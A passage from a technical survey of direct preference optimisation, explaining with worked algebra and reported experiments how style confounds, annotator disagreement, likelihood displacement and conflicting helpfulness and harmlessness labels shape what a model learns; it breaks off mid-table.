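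The effect was large in practice. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B as the two sources, the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset built from many models and a judge. Responses from a pair of OLMo 2 models were almost the same length, but a simple classifier could separate preferred from rejected answers on maths problems by formatting alone, with an AUROC of 83% (50% is chance). For another pair of models, the AUROC was 100%.

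Models trained on such pairs fitted the labels better but learned less from them. OLMo2-1B-SFT gained an average of 4.80 percentage points over four benchmarks when trained on the original dataset, but lost 0.14 points when trained on data from single pairs of models. Curci and colleagues didn't alter the style features directly, so they can't say how much of the loss style caused. As an indirect test, they drew responses from nine models without using a judge. This improved the average score of three of the four models they trained, though by much less than the judged dataset did.

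Models that answer questions about images can ignore the image entirely. A good answer has to read well and match the image, but a single preference label covers both. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 preference pairs of this kind, once with the images and once without them. The version trained without images did about as well or slightly better on a hallucination benchmark, apparently because the differences in the text were enough to fit the labels.

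They then added pairs in which only the image differs, so the model can't use the question or answer to tell which is preferred. They also added a term that keeps the probability of the preferred response from falling. The benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 2.11 before training, 2.28 with standard DPO and 2.96 with the full method. On a second model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, standard DPO had the opposite of the intended effect, raising the hallucination rate from 0.57 to 0.65, while the full method lowered it to 0.54.

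### When the objective also chooses the prompts

Another problem arises when a dataset mixes labels from two objectives and the objective also influenced which prompts were included. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat this as confounding, where a common cause makes two things vary together, in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. In the helpful-harmless data, the objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) determined both the kind of prompt, such as "Write a poem about friendship" or "Explain how to hack a phone", and the standard annotators used to judge the responses. In SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, the community affects the questions, the answers and the votes.

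A model can fit mixed data like this by learning to refuse dangerous-looking prompts and help with ordinary ones. The data don't show how a refusal to write a poem rates on harmlessness, or how the two standards compare on a borderline question like the one about the painkiller. Le and colleagues propose inserting each mode into the prompt in turn and averaging the DPO losses. In causal inference this is called backdoor adjustment, and it requires knowing what the label would be under each mode, but their algorithm keeps the recorded label whichever mode it inserts. This can make the model less sensitive to the mode, but it doesn't provide the missing labels.

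The link between prompt and mode may not be a bias. A developer presumably wants harmlessness to count for more when someone asks how to hack a phone. Removing the link makes more sense for Reddit, where a community's taste in answers may have little to do with their quality.

### What one label recovers when annotators disagree

Annotators who give one verdict must weigh the objectives themselves, and they may weigh them differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these weightings hidden context, their term for anything that affects the label but is not in the model's input.

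Suppose ten annotators compare the painkiller responses, and each chooses the one they rate higher. Eight care mainly about helpfulness and rate a higher by 1 point. Two care mainly about harmlessness and rate b higher by 10 points. On average b is ahead by 1.2 points, but a gets 80% of the votes, so the margin settles at ln 4 = 1.386 in favour of a. If the two who prefer b had rated it only 0.1 points above a, a would have been ahead on average by 0.78 points, but the votes would have been the same, so no training method can distinguish the two cases using the votes alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine which response has the higher average utility.

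They also prove that when many responses are compared in random pairs, preference learning instead ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating another. How strongly someone prefers a response matters only as far as it changes the outcomes of comparisons. In their example, an assistant for college applicants has mostly well-off users. Most of them prefer answers without information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it.

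In an experiment, they trained reward models on the helpful-harmless data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer:

| Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mixed model kept most of the helpfulness but was nearly seven times as likely to prefer the jailbroken response as the model trained on harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a range of utilities for each response rather than one number. Judging responses by the low end of that range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4%, and helpfulness accuracy was 66.2%.

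Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count ranks responses by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. This condition is unlikely to hold for the painkiller pair, because the people who care about harm disagree with the others about one response in particular. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that Borda count gives little weight to extreme preferences, which can be an advantage because a system that catered to the people with the strongest feelings could be dangerous.

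Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the result to DPO and also find that the ranking depends on which other responses are in the dataset. In their example, one group of users rates three responses 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group rates them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. DPO favours it when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but favours the first when that share rises to 4%, because the first beats the third more often than the second does. Infinite data would not change this. They also applied Borda count to 1,519 questions from Pew surveys and found that changing how often each answer option appeared could alter the ranking in 20% of them.

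Borda count can also rank a mediocre option first. Shirali and colleagues imagine one group that strongly prefers long summaries, one that strongly prefers short ones, and one that slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, yet DPO ranks them first. With two objectives, DPO could similarly favour an answer that is neither very helpful nor very safe.

The solution is to collect more than anonymous votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that comparisons of two responses can't separate hidden groups of annotators, and that annotators should compare three responses or give other richer feedback. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which labels came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO.

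If every type of annotator labels every pair, there is an exact method that uses only the pairs on which all of them agree. For two types with reward gaps d1 and d2, the odds of both choosing a rather than both choosing b are e^(d1 + d2), so the sum of the gaps can be estimated from unanimous votes but not from mixed ones. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any exact loss of this kind must discard the pairs on which people disagree, but their proof doesn't settle the case of two objectives.

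## What happens to the probability of each response

DPO trains the margin, which is a difference between two changes, so very different outcomes can give the same margin. With β = 0.1, for example:

| Change in log π(a) | Change in log π(b) | Margin u |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 1 |
| −10 | −20 | 1 |
| +20 | +10 | 1 |

The DPO loss is the same in every row. But where the log-probability of response a has fallen by 10, that response is about 22,000 times less likely than in the reference model, and the probability it lost has gone to responses outside the pair.

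Suppose the two answers to the painkiller question are now a clear, safe one (a) and a careless one that tells the user to double the dose (b). Answer a is better on both objectives, so this is an agreeing pair. The developer wants the model to give answers like a, for helpfulness, and never to give b, for harmlessness. If the probabilities of both answers fall, the model becomes safer but less likely to give the helpful answer. If both rise, it also becomes more likely to give the careless one. Loss weights can't correct either outcome, because they have no effect on agreeing pairs.

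### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when the two probabilities move together. Let g_a and g_b be the gradients of log π(a) and log π(b). A DPO step for a label that prefers a moves the parameters along g_a − g_b, the direction of the margin's gradient. For a small step,

change in log π(a) ≈ C · (‖g_a‖² − g_a·g_b)

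change in log π(b) ≈ C · (g_a·g_b − ‖g_b‖²)

where C is a positive number that contains the learning rate, β and the factor σ(−u). The inner product g_a·g_b is positive if making one response more likely also makes the other more likely. So a rises only if the inner product is smaller than ‖g_a‖², and b falls only if it is smaller than ‖g_b‖². The margin grows in any case, because the difference between the two changes is C·‖g_a − g_b‖². Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

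This failure can occur in a model with only two parameters. Suppose the gradients of log π(a) and log π(b) are g_a = (1, 1) and g_b = (3, 1). Their squared lengths are 2 and 10, and their inner product is 4. Because the inner product is larger than the squared length of g_a, a becomes less likely. The step is along g_a − g_b = (−2, 0), so in units of C, log π(a) changes by −2 and log π(b) by −6. Both responses become less likely, although the margin between them grows by 4β in the same units.

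Reversing the label reverses both changes, to +2 and +6 (derived here). In the original painkiller pair, a is the dosing schedule and b is the warning. Oddly, with these gradients, a step on the harmlessness label would make the dosing schedule more likely, and a step on the helpfulness label would make it less likely.

Inner products tend to be large because two responses to one prompt share much of their wording. Yuan and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both labels were followed by the same words, the correct response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The direction also depends on the model. After training on the same summarisation dataset, the preferred and rejected responses both became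 more likely in Mistral 7B and less likely in Llama-3 8B.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the probability of preferred responses falls while the loss improves. This does little damage if the probability moves to equally good responses.

Their simplest experiments used one prompt and one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place. They attribute this to training moving the model along the difference between the vectors for the two tokens. "No" and "Never" share much of their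 meaning, so the difference contains little of it and can point towards "Yes".

Yuan and colleagues proved that DPO behaves well on single-token responses, but their proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and that the model gives every candidate token the same probability. Razin and colleagues' analysis lets training change the internal representations too.

The failure was more serious in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two responses to each prompt, and labelled refusals as preferred. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a second model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on test prompts fell similarly. This reversal happened without a competing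 objective, since none of the labels rewarded compliance for the sake of helpfulness.

These models are from 2024, but the effect also appears in later work. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries for four passes over the data. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass. In a vision-language experiment from *ACPO* (2026), DPO reached a margin of about 27, with the preferred response at +2 and the rejected one at −25. The preferred response was still above its reference level, but it had been higher earlier in training.

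### Incentives and scores

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, put DPO and many of its variants into one formula. For a label that prefers a, every such loss moves the parameters along

d_a · g_a − d_b · g_b

The paper calls the two gradients "scores" and the multipliers d_a and d_b "incentives". The scores depend on the model and the responses, and the choice of loss affects only the incentives. In DPO, both incentives equal βσ(−u). Adding a likelihood term (the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, multiplied by a weight λ) raises d_a by λ and does not change d_b.

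What matters is the ratio d_a/d_b. If the inner product is positive, a rises when the ratio is above g_a·g_b/‖g_a‖², and b falls when it is below ‖g_b‖²/g_a·g_b. Chen and colleagues call the range between these values the "disentanglement band". In the two-parameter example it runs from 2 to 2.5, so DPO, with a ratio of 1, lies below it. The table gives the first step at β = 0.1, for a push of 1 on b (derived here):

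| Loss | d_a/d_b | Change in log π(a) | Change in log π(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | −2 | −6 |
| DPO with likelihood term, λ = 0.06 | 2.2 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| DPO with likelihood term, λ = 1 | 21 | +38 | +74 |
| DPO with reward calibration | 2.24 | +0.47 | −1.06 |

With λ = 1, the careless line gains even more than the good answer, so the margin between them shrinks. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when training with CPO, a DPO variant with a likelihood term. CPO often overshot the band, and both responses became more likely.

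Their remedy, reward calibration, measures the lengths of the two gradients during training and rescales the incentives to keep the ratio near ‖g_b‖/‖g_a‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Yuan and colleagues had proposed the same balance in 2024, by scaling each gradient to length 1.

The benchmark results are mixed. Calibration raised the average score of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 24.26 to 36.44, but the uncalibrated model had scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would give, so most of the gain came from repairing a failed run. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose by only 0.48 points, and the changes were close to zero for methods that already worked well.

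### Likelihood terms and penalties

The most common fix is to add a likelihood term, as Li, Zhang and colleagues also do in their self-improvement method, SIPO. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop, but Razin and colleagues got higher refusal rates by removing pairs with similar responses.

The weight λ is hard to set because it stays constant while DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows. In the example, λ = 0.06 puts the first step inside the band, but once the margin reaches 0.41, the ratio passes 2.5 and b starts to rise again (derived here, with the gradients held fixed). *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradient. With the common settings β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the likelihood term's push on the preferred response is at least ten times DPO's, and the model can move far from the reference.

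Maintaining the probability of the preferred response doesn't necessarily preserve performance on other tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on financial documents using a loss with a likelihood term and log-probabilities averaged per token. The log-probabilities of the preferred responses stayed almost exactly at their reference level, and over 96% of the margin came from lowering those of the rejected responses. Accuracy at extracting fields from filings fell by only 0.55 points, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task missing from the preference pairs, fell by 30 points. No control run omitted the likelihood term, so it's unclear which part of the loss caused the drop.

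DPO-Positive penalises the model only when the preferred response's probability falls below its reference level. A penalty weight of λ multiplies the incentive for a by 1 + λ below that level and leaves it unchanged above. In the two-parameter example, if λ is at least 1, a stays at about its reference level while b keeps falling (derived here). The developer gets rid of the careless line, but the model doesn't use the good answer more often. Real runs can do better. In Yuan and colleagues' Mistral experiment, the preferred responses became more likely under DPO-Positive.

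Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces π(b) in the loss with a mixture, λπ(b) + (1 − λ)π_ref(b). The mixture stays above zero even if π(b) drops to zero, which limits how much lowering π(b) can reduce the loss. For a single pair whose loss never rises during training, they prove that π(a) stays above (1 − λ)π_ref(a), or half its starting value at λ = 0.5. But the bound also weakens the pressure to lower π(b). In the example with λ = 0.5, π(b) settles at two thirds of its reference value (derived here), so training comes nowhere near teaching the model never to say b.

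Pipano and colleagues instead change how the loss measures drift from the reference model. Their method, SquaredPO, strengthens the pull on a response as its probability falls. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, only 4.21% kept losing it, although preferred responses still became less likely on average. After four passes, SquaredPO's summaries beat the reference model's 51.0% of the time, against 34.7% for DPO. However, the formula does not reward raising a response above e (about 2.7) times its reference probability (derived here).

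Changes to the loss may also matter less than these individual results suggest. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), none of 20 DPO variants significantly outperformed standard DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model after correction for multiple comparisons. That experiment measured task accuracy, so a variant could still have improved the balance between two objectives without significantly improving accuracy.

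### Which fixes serve both objectives

The agreeing pair is meant to teach more of a for helpfulness and less of b for harmlessness, so a developer needs a loss that stays inside the band. Reward calibration is designed to do this directly. Another way is to give each response its own loss, as *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does for safety training. One term raises the probability of the safe response with constant strength, while the other lowers the probability of the harmful response and weakens as that response becomes less likely.

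In the example, the probabilities of both responses would still fall at first, because the two terms start with equal strength. Later, at β = 0.1, b's probability settles at about a millionth of its reference value while a's keeps rising. This result is derived here, again with fixed gradients and without the partial harmful answers that Zhao and colleagues add to the prompts. Unlike in DPO with an added likelihood term, the strength of the term that lowers b's probability depends only on that probability, so it increases again whenever b's probability starts to rise.

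Lowering the probability of b may also contribute to DPO's effect on new prompts. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) splits DPO's gradient into the part that raises preferred responses and the part that lowers rejected ones, and compares each with the direction of the trained model's final answers. On prompts from a related dataset, the raising part moved the model towards those answers early in training, and the lowering part did so later. A developer who weakens the lowering part to protect a could therefore lose some of DPO's effect on new prompts.

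Calibration doesn't remove the conflict between two labels that prefer different responses in the same pair. The calibrated step for a label that prefers a is along g_a/‖g_a‖ − g_b/‖g_b‖. Swapping the label swaps the two terms, which reverses the direction (derived here). Calibration can ensure that the harmlessness label makes the dosing schedule less likely and the warning more likely, but the helpfulness label still does the reverse.

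Likelihood terms and DPO-Positive penalties, applied once for each label, help keep the probability of both responses from falling. This is useful if the developer wants the model to be able to give either answer. But if harmlessness means never giving the dosing schedule, keeping up its probability for the sake of helpfulness conflicts with that objective. Separate losses don't solve this, because one would raise the probability of the schedule and the other would lower it.

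*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) penalises a third response, the answer the reference model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step. Sun abbreviates the method to DPOP, which is also the usual abbreviation for DPO-Positive. The penalty applies only while the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and it raised a length-adjusted win rate for Llama-3-8B from 41.84% with DPO to 46.35%. On a conflicting pair, the response that one of the two labels rejects is almost always the more likely one, so the penalty would almost always apply (derived here). Training would keep pushing the model away from the reference model's answer, even if that answer was a good compromise between the schedule and the warning.

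## How the share of conflicting pairs decides which objective wins

On a conflicting pair, one objective can gain only if the other loses. The agreeing pairs in the dataset teach both objectives and can offset that loss. Whether they do depends on the weights, the number of conflicting pairs, and how much learning from one pair carries over to others.

### The balance at the first step

Suppose every pair in a dataset has one label for helpfulness (objective 1) and one for harmlessness (objective 2). In each pair, let a be the more helpful response, and let v again be the direction in which the pair's margin rises fastest. Let A be the sum of the vectors v over all agreeing pairs, and C the sum over all conflicting pairs. A step along either sum favours the more helpful responses, but these are also the more harmless responses only in the agreeing pairs.

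At the start of training every margin is 0, so every label pushes with strength one half. The summed gradients are (derived here, as are the other formulas up to the measured conflict rates)

∇L1 = −½(A + C)

∇L2 = −½(A − C)

The dot product of the two objectives' gradients is ¼(|A|² − |C|²). The gradients therefore oppose each other, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, exactly when C is longer than A.

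A step on the weighted DPO loss moves the parameters along

w1·(A + C) + w2·(A − C) = A + (w1 − w2)·C

The agreeing pairs push at full strength whatever the weights are, while the conflicting pairs push only with the difference between the weights. To first order, this step makes harmlessness worse when

(w1 − w2)·|C|² + 2·w2·A·C > |A|²

The first term is the direct damage from the conflicting pairs, and |A|² is the benefit from the agreeing pairs. The middle term is the net spillover between the two groups, since training on one also changes the margins of the other. If the developer trains on the helpfulness labels alone, w2 is 0 and the condition becomes |C| > |A|.

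### What follows from the conflict rate alone

The number of conflicting pairs is enough to settle the matter only under two further assumptions: that the vectors of different pairs are all at right angles to each other, and that they are equally long. The squared length of each sum is then proportional to the number of pairs in it, and A·C is 0. For a conflict rate c, harmlessness gets worse at the first step when (w1 − w2)·c > 1 − c, which simplifies to

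w1 > 1/(2c)

At a conflict rate of 60%, a helpfulness weight above 0.83 causes a reversal at the first step. At 50% or less, no weight causes one.

Right angles mean that learning one pair leaves the margins of all other pairs alone, so it is also possible to work out where very long training would end. The agreeing pairs' losses go to 0. Each conflicting pair settles at u = ln(w1/w2), where its harmlessness loss is −ln w2. The average harmlessness loss ends above its starting value of 0.693 if w2 is below 2^(−1/c), and this happens at much milder weights:

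| Conflict rate | Reversal at the first step if w1 is above | Reversal after very long training if w1 is above |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | never | 0.98 |
| 30% | never | 0.90 |
| 54% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.54 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a conflict rate of 60%, harmlessness improves very slightly at first and then gets worse, ending at an average loss of 0.966. An agreeing pair can lower the harmlessness loss by at most 0.693, because a loss can't go below zero, but each conflicting pair raises it by 0.916. Two or three passes over the data would give results somewhere between the two columns.

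### Where the simple rule breaks down

The vectors v of real pairs are not all at right angles to each other. If the more helpful response is usually the longer one, for instance, many of the vectors share a component that makes answers longer. When vectors are partly aligned like this, the squared length of their sum grows faster than the number of pairs. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs agree and have unit vectors at right angles to each other, while the unit vectors of any two of the 100 conflicting pairs have a cosine of 0.1. Then |A|² is 900 but |C|² is 1,090, so a conflict rate of 10% is enough to set the two objectives against each other. Alignment among the agreeing pairs has the opposite effect and can protect an objective at a high conflict rate. A small cosine matters more in a large dataset because the number of cosine terms in the squared length grows with the square of the number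 of pairs.

The vectors needn't be equally long either. Pairs with long responses, for example, may count for more than their number suggests.

Spillover can determine which objective wins even when the weights are equal. The two labels then cancel on every conflicting pair at the first step, so the model moves only along A. Up to a common factor, helpfulness gains |A|² + A·C and harmlessness gains |A|² − A·C. Which objective gains more depends on the sign of A·C, which the conflict rate doesn't determine.

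In the earlier model with one feature for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, suppose the agreeing pairs have features (4, 1), the conflicting pairs have (4, −1), and 60% of pairs conflict. Averaged over the dataset, A is (1.6, 0.4) and C is (2.4, −0.6), so |A|² is 2.72 and A·C is 3.60. Because A·C is larger, harmlessness gets worse on the training pairs as a whole, despite equal weights. The agreeing pairs teach the model to favour whatever makes answers helpful, such as detail, and this also makes it favour the dosing schedule over the warning.

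The condition also describes only one small step of plain gradient descent over the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small batches and optimisers such as AdamW. It covers only the average loss on the training pairs, and a model's new answers can get better or worse for reasons this loss doesn't capture, including a fall in the probability of both responses.

### How often objectives disagree

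Researchers define conflict in several ways. Li and colleagues count a pair as conflicting if any two of its objectives disagree. Tsoi and Dönmez compare two objectives at a time and drop ties. Xu and colleagues count a pair as conflicting unless the response preferred for one objective also beats the other response on a second objective, so ties count as conflicts. Liu and Yan treat ties as non-conflicting. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compare the label for one aspect of quality with the overall preference.

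| Dataset | What may disagree | Conflict rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 53.8% | Li and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness label and safety score | 2.5% | Liu and Yan |
| HelpSteer | Any of 3, 4 or 5 objectives | 11.9%, 15.9%, 17.9% | Li and colleagues |
| HelpSteer | Helpfulness and one other objective | 2.7% (correctness) to 77.4% (brevity) | Tsoi and Dönmez |
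| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | about 40% | Xu and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness and brevity | 57% | Liu and Yan |
| UltraFeedback | Helpfulness and one other objective | 16.4% to 19.2% | Tsoi and Dönmez |
| UltraFeedback | One aspect and the overall preference | nearly 30% | Zhang and colleagues |
| TL;DR summaries | Human preference and brevity | 58% | Liu and Yan |

The first two rows show that the share of conflicting pairs depends heavily on how conflict is defined. The BeaverTails data that Li and colleagues used is PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, from the same family as the dataset in the second row. But Li and colleagues compared two preference labels, while Liu and Yan compared a label with a score and counted equal scores as agreement. A developer who read only one of these rows could conclude that helpfulness and safety conflict on most pairs or on hardly any, depending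 on which row it was.

Preprocessing also affects the share of conflicting pairs. Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and verbosity (how long and detailed an answer is) disagreed on 22.6% of HelpSteer pairs when they kept almost all of the data, but on 15.9% when they limited training examples to 512 tokens, which left about a third of the pairs. Li and colleagues also removed HelpSteer examples over 512 tokens, which may help explain why their conflict rate for five objectives is lower than Tsoi and Dönmez's rate for helpfulness and verbosity alone.

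Under Li and colleagues' definition, adding objectives raises the conflict rate, since each new one is another possible source of conflict. Reversing an objective turns every agreeing pair into a conflicting one and vice versa, so A and C change places in the formulas above. For example, the conflict rate between helpfulness and verbosity is 22.6%, so the rate between helpfulness and brevity is 77.4%.

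Zhang and colleagues attribute the conflicts they count mainly to poor data quality rather than to real trade-offs. That explanation is plausible for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored closely related qualities such as honesty and truthfulness, but not for a pair like the painkiller example.

### Weighing the pairs by how much they differ

A pair whose preferred response is three characters longer presumably teaches less about length than one whose preferred response is 300 characters longer. Liu and Yan use this idea to estimate the balance before training. They add up how much better the preferred response is on the second criterion across all matching pairs, then divide by how much worse it is across all conflict pairs. If the ratio is below 1, they expect ordinary DPO to make the second criterion worse. This resembles the condition |C| > |A| for training on one set of labels, but it uses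 measured gaps instead of gradient vectors.

Differences in the length gaps can change the estimate noticeably. The TL;DR summaries have a conflict rate of 58%, which would give a ratio of 0.72 if the gaps were equal. The actual ratio is 0.59 because the conflicting pairs differ in length by more on average than the matching pairs.

Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets and gave the conflict pairs average weights between 0 and 1. With these pairs at full weight, the second criterion got worse on all five datasets with a ratio below 1 and stayed about the same on PKU-SafeRLHF, as predicted. On HelpSteer2, the expected response length rose by 20 characters when all pairs had full weight and fell by 46 without the conflict pairs.

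However, the test was easy. The five datasets where the criterion got worse have conflict rates of 56% to 71%, and the sixth has a rate of 2.5%, so checking whether most pairs conflict would have given the same six answers. Liu and Yan also measured the effect using the probabilities of the two responses in each training pair, rather than answers to new prompts.

Liu and Yan's results suggest that conflict pairs gain influence during training. The ratio should also equal the weight on conflict pairs at which the criterion neither improves nor worsens. On four of the five datasets, the actual weight was lower than predicted, with the largest difference on a set of calculation problems (about 0.50 instead of 0.80). When they recomputed the ratio during training on HelpSteer2, it had fallen from 0.71 to 0.60. After allowing for the size of the gaps, the learning signal had shrunk more on the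 matching pairs than on the conflict pairs.

### Changing the conflict rate on purpose

Li and colleagues varied the share of conflicting pairs by drawing equal-sized subsets from each dataset in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness for BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity for HelpSteer. They trained Alpaca-7B on each subset with two methods. MODPO trains on one objective's labels and adds the other objective's reward gap to the loss as a margin. DPO soups trains one model per objective and averages their parameters. They varied the weights on the two objectives to obtain a front of trade-offs for each subset, which they scored with reward models.

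The fronts moved down as the conflict rate rose, for both methods and both datasets. Helpfulness and harmlessness lost more than correctness and verbosity. At 90% conflict, the front from DPO soups came close to the scores of the model before preference training. Repeating the BeaverTails experiment with DPO soups on LLaMA-2-7B, a somewhat stronger model, produced the same pattern.

At low conflict rates, the scores varied less across the weights, so a developer had less choice between helpful and harmless models. Li and colleagues suspect that controlling the conflict rate makes the data less versatile, which limits how far a single objective can improve.

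For DPO soups, the algebra explains both results more directly (derived here). At the first step, the helpfulness model moves along A + C and the harmlessness model along A − C. Their weighted average moves along A + (w1 − w2)·C, exactly as with the weighted DPO loss, so the weights affect only C, the contribution of the conflicting pairs. If 90% of pairs conflict, A is small, and mixtures with roughly equal weights stay close to the reference model. If no pairs conflict, C is 0. Both models then train on the same pairs with the same labels and differ only through randomness in training, so changing the weights has almost no effect.

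This explains the middle of the front better than its ends, where each model trains on only one objective's labels and nothing cancels. The agreeing pairs may also have been better training data. An answer that wins on both objectives may be clearly better written, and the experiment changed which responses the model saw as well as how often the labels disagreed. Keeping the pairs fixed and flipping one objective's labels would separate these effects. The HelpSteer results also rest on little data, because Li and colleagues had only 970 training pairs left from which to draw the subsets.

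Xu and colleagues compared the two extremes. They started from a model already trained for harmlessness and trained it further on helpfulness preferences, using all of the pairs, only those where the more helpful response was also more harmless ("reward-consistent" pairs), or only the rest:

| Training pairs | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.38% | 35.90% |
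| All | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent only | 43.12% | 74.12% |
| Consistent only | 90.96% | 43.35% |

Training on the inconsistent pairs improved helpfulness but lowered harmlessness by 47 points, while training on the consistent pairs improved both. These changes are in the expected directions, which Xu and colleagues' lemma about single pairs would also suggest. For the weighted DPO loss, the lemma extends to a whole dataset of consistent pairs, because C is 0 and the two gradients are identical at the first step.

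The size of the effects is more surprising. Xu and colleagues give an inconsistency rate of about 40% for HelpSteer2. If the rate here was similar, most pairs agreed, and the simple rule would predict no reversal at the first step. Yet training on the full dataset lowered the harmless rate by 34 points. The inconsistent pairs may share a direction, such as a willingness to answer dangerous questions, which would make C long relative to the number of pairs. The starting point also mattered, because a harmless rate of 90.38% could rise by less than 10 points but fall by up to 90.

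Training on the consistent pairs alone produced only a fifth of the helpfulness gain from the full dataset (7.45 points against 36.39). Xu and colleagues suggest that leaving out the other pairs discards useful information about helpfulness. Liu and Yan also trained models without the conflict pairs. On four datasets, these models achieved 7% to 41% of ordinary DPO's gain in favouring the preferred response. On the TL;DR summaries, they did worse than the starting model.

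Part of this loss could come from having fewer pairs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) controls for this by comparing its method for choosing training pairs with a variant that replaces conflicting pairs with the same number of non-conflicting ones. The replacement lowered the average reward in all nine settings, most of all on PKU-SafeRLHF. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who got better results with fewer conflicting pairs in a dataset of fixed size. The results may differ because this method keeps the conflicting pairs it estimates to be most informative, while Li and colleagues set only the proportion of conflicting pairs.

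At a conflict rate of 100%, A is 0. The balance then predicts that the model learns nothing with equal weights, and that using unequal weights improves one objective and worsens the other. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports results for a subset in which the helpfulness and honesty labels always disagree. Ordinary DPO on both sets of labels lowered the helpfulness score from 0.580 to 0.340 and the honesty score from 0.304 to 0.073.

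A trade-off between labels can't explain why both scores fell. Possible causes include the fall in probability of both responses, described earlier, and noise from training steps that keep pushing in opposite directions. MODPO and DPO soups slightly raised both scores on the same subset. So even if no step can lower both losses on such pairs, a model can learn from them to improve its own answers on both objectives.

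### Predicting the result before training

In September 2026, Tsoi and Dönmez tested two measurements that take little compute, to see whether they could predict if one model can serve both objectives or if the developer has to choose a trade-off. The first is the conflict rate. The second is the correlation between scores on the two objectives, calculated from the reference model's answers to 400 prompts, with one answer per prompt.

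The conflict rate and the correlation can both be high because the conflict rate compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas the correlation compares responses to different prompts. If some prompts are hard in every respect, their responses will score low on both objectives, and the correlation will be high even if the objectives often rank two responses to the same prompt differently.

Tsoi and Dönmez combined helpfulness with each of seven other objectives. For verbosity, they trained some models to give longer answers and others to give shorter ones, which made eight settings in total. In each setting they trained MODPO models at five or six weights and scored the models' answers with ArmoRM, a reward model that rates several qualities separately. They used two 2023 models, LLaMA-2-7B for HelpSteer and Alpaca-7B for UltraFeedback, and trained each MODPO model only once.

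The last two columns of the table give the number of weights at which both average scores were higher than the reference model's. For the first of these, the models picked the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). For the second, Tsoi and Dönmez had the same models, including the reference, generate their answers again with a repetition penalty and a ban on repeated four-token sequences. The counts come from their full table of scores.

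| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improve, greedy decoding | Both improve, repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer correctness | 0.981 | 2.7% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
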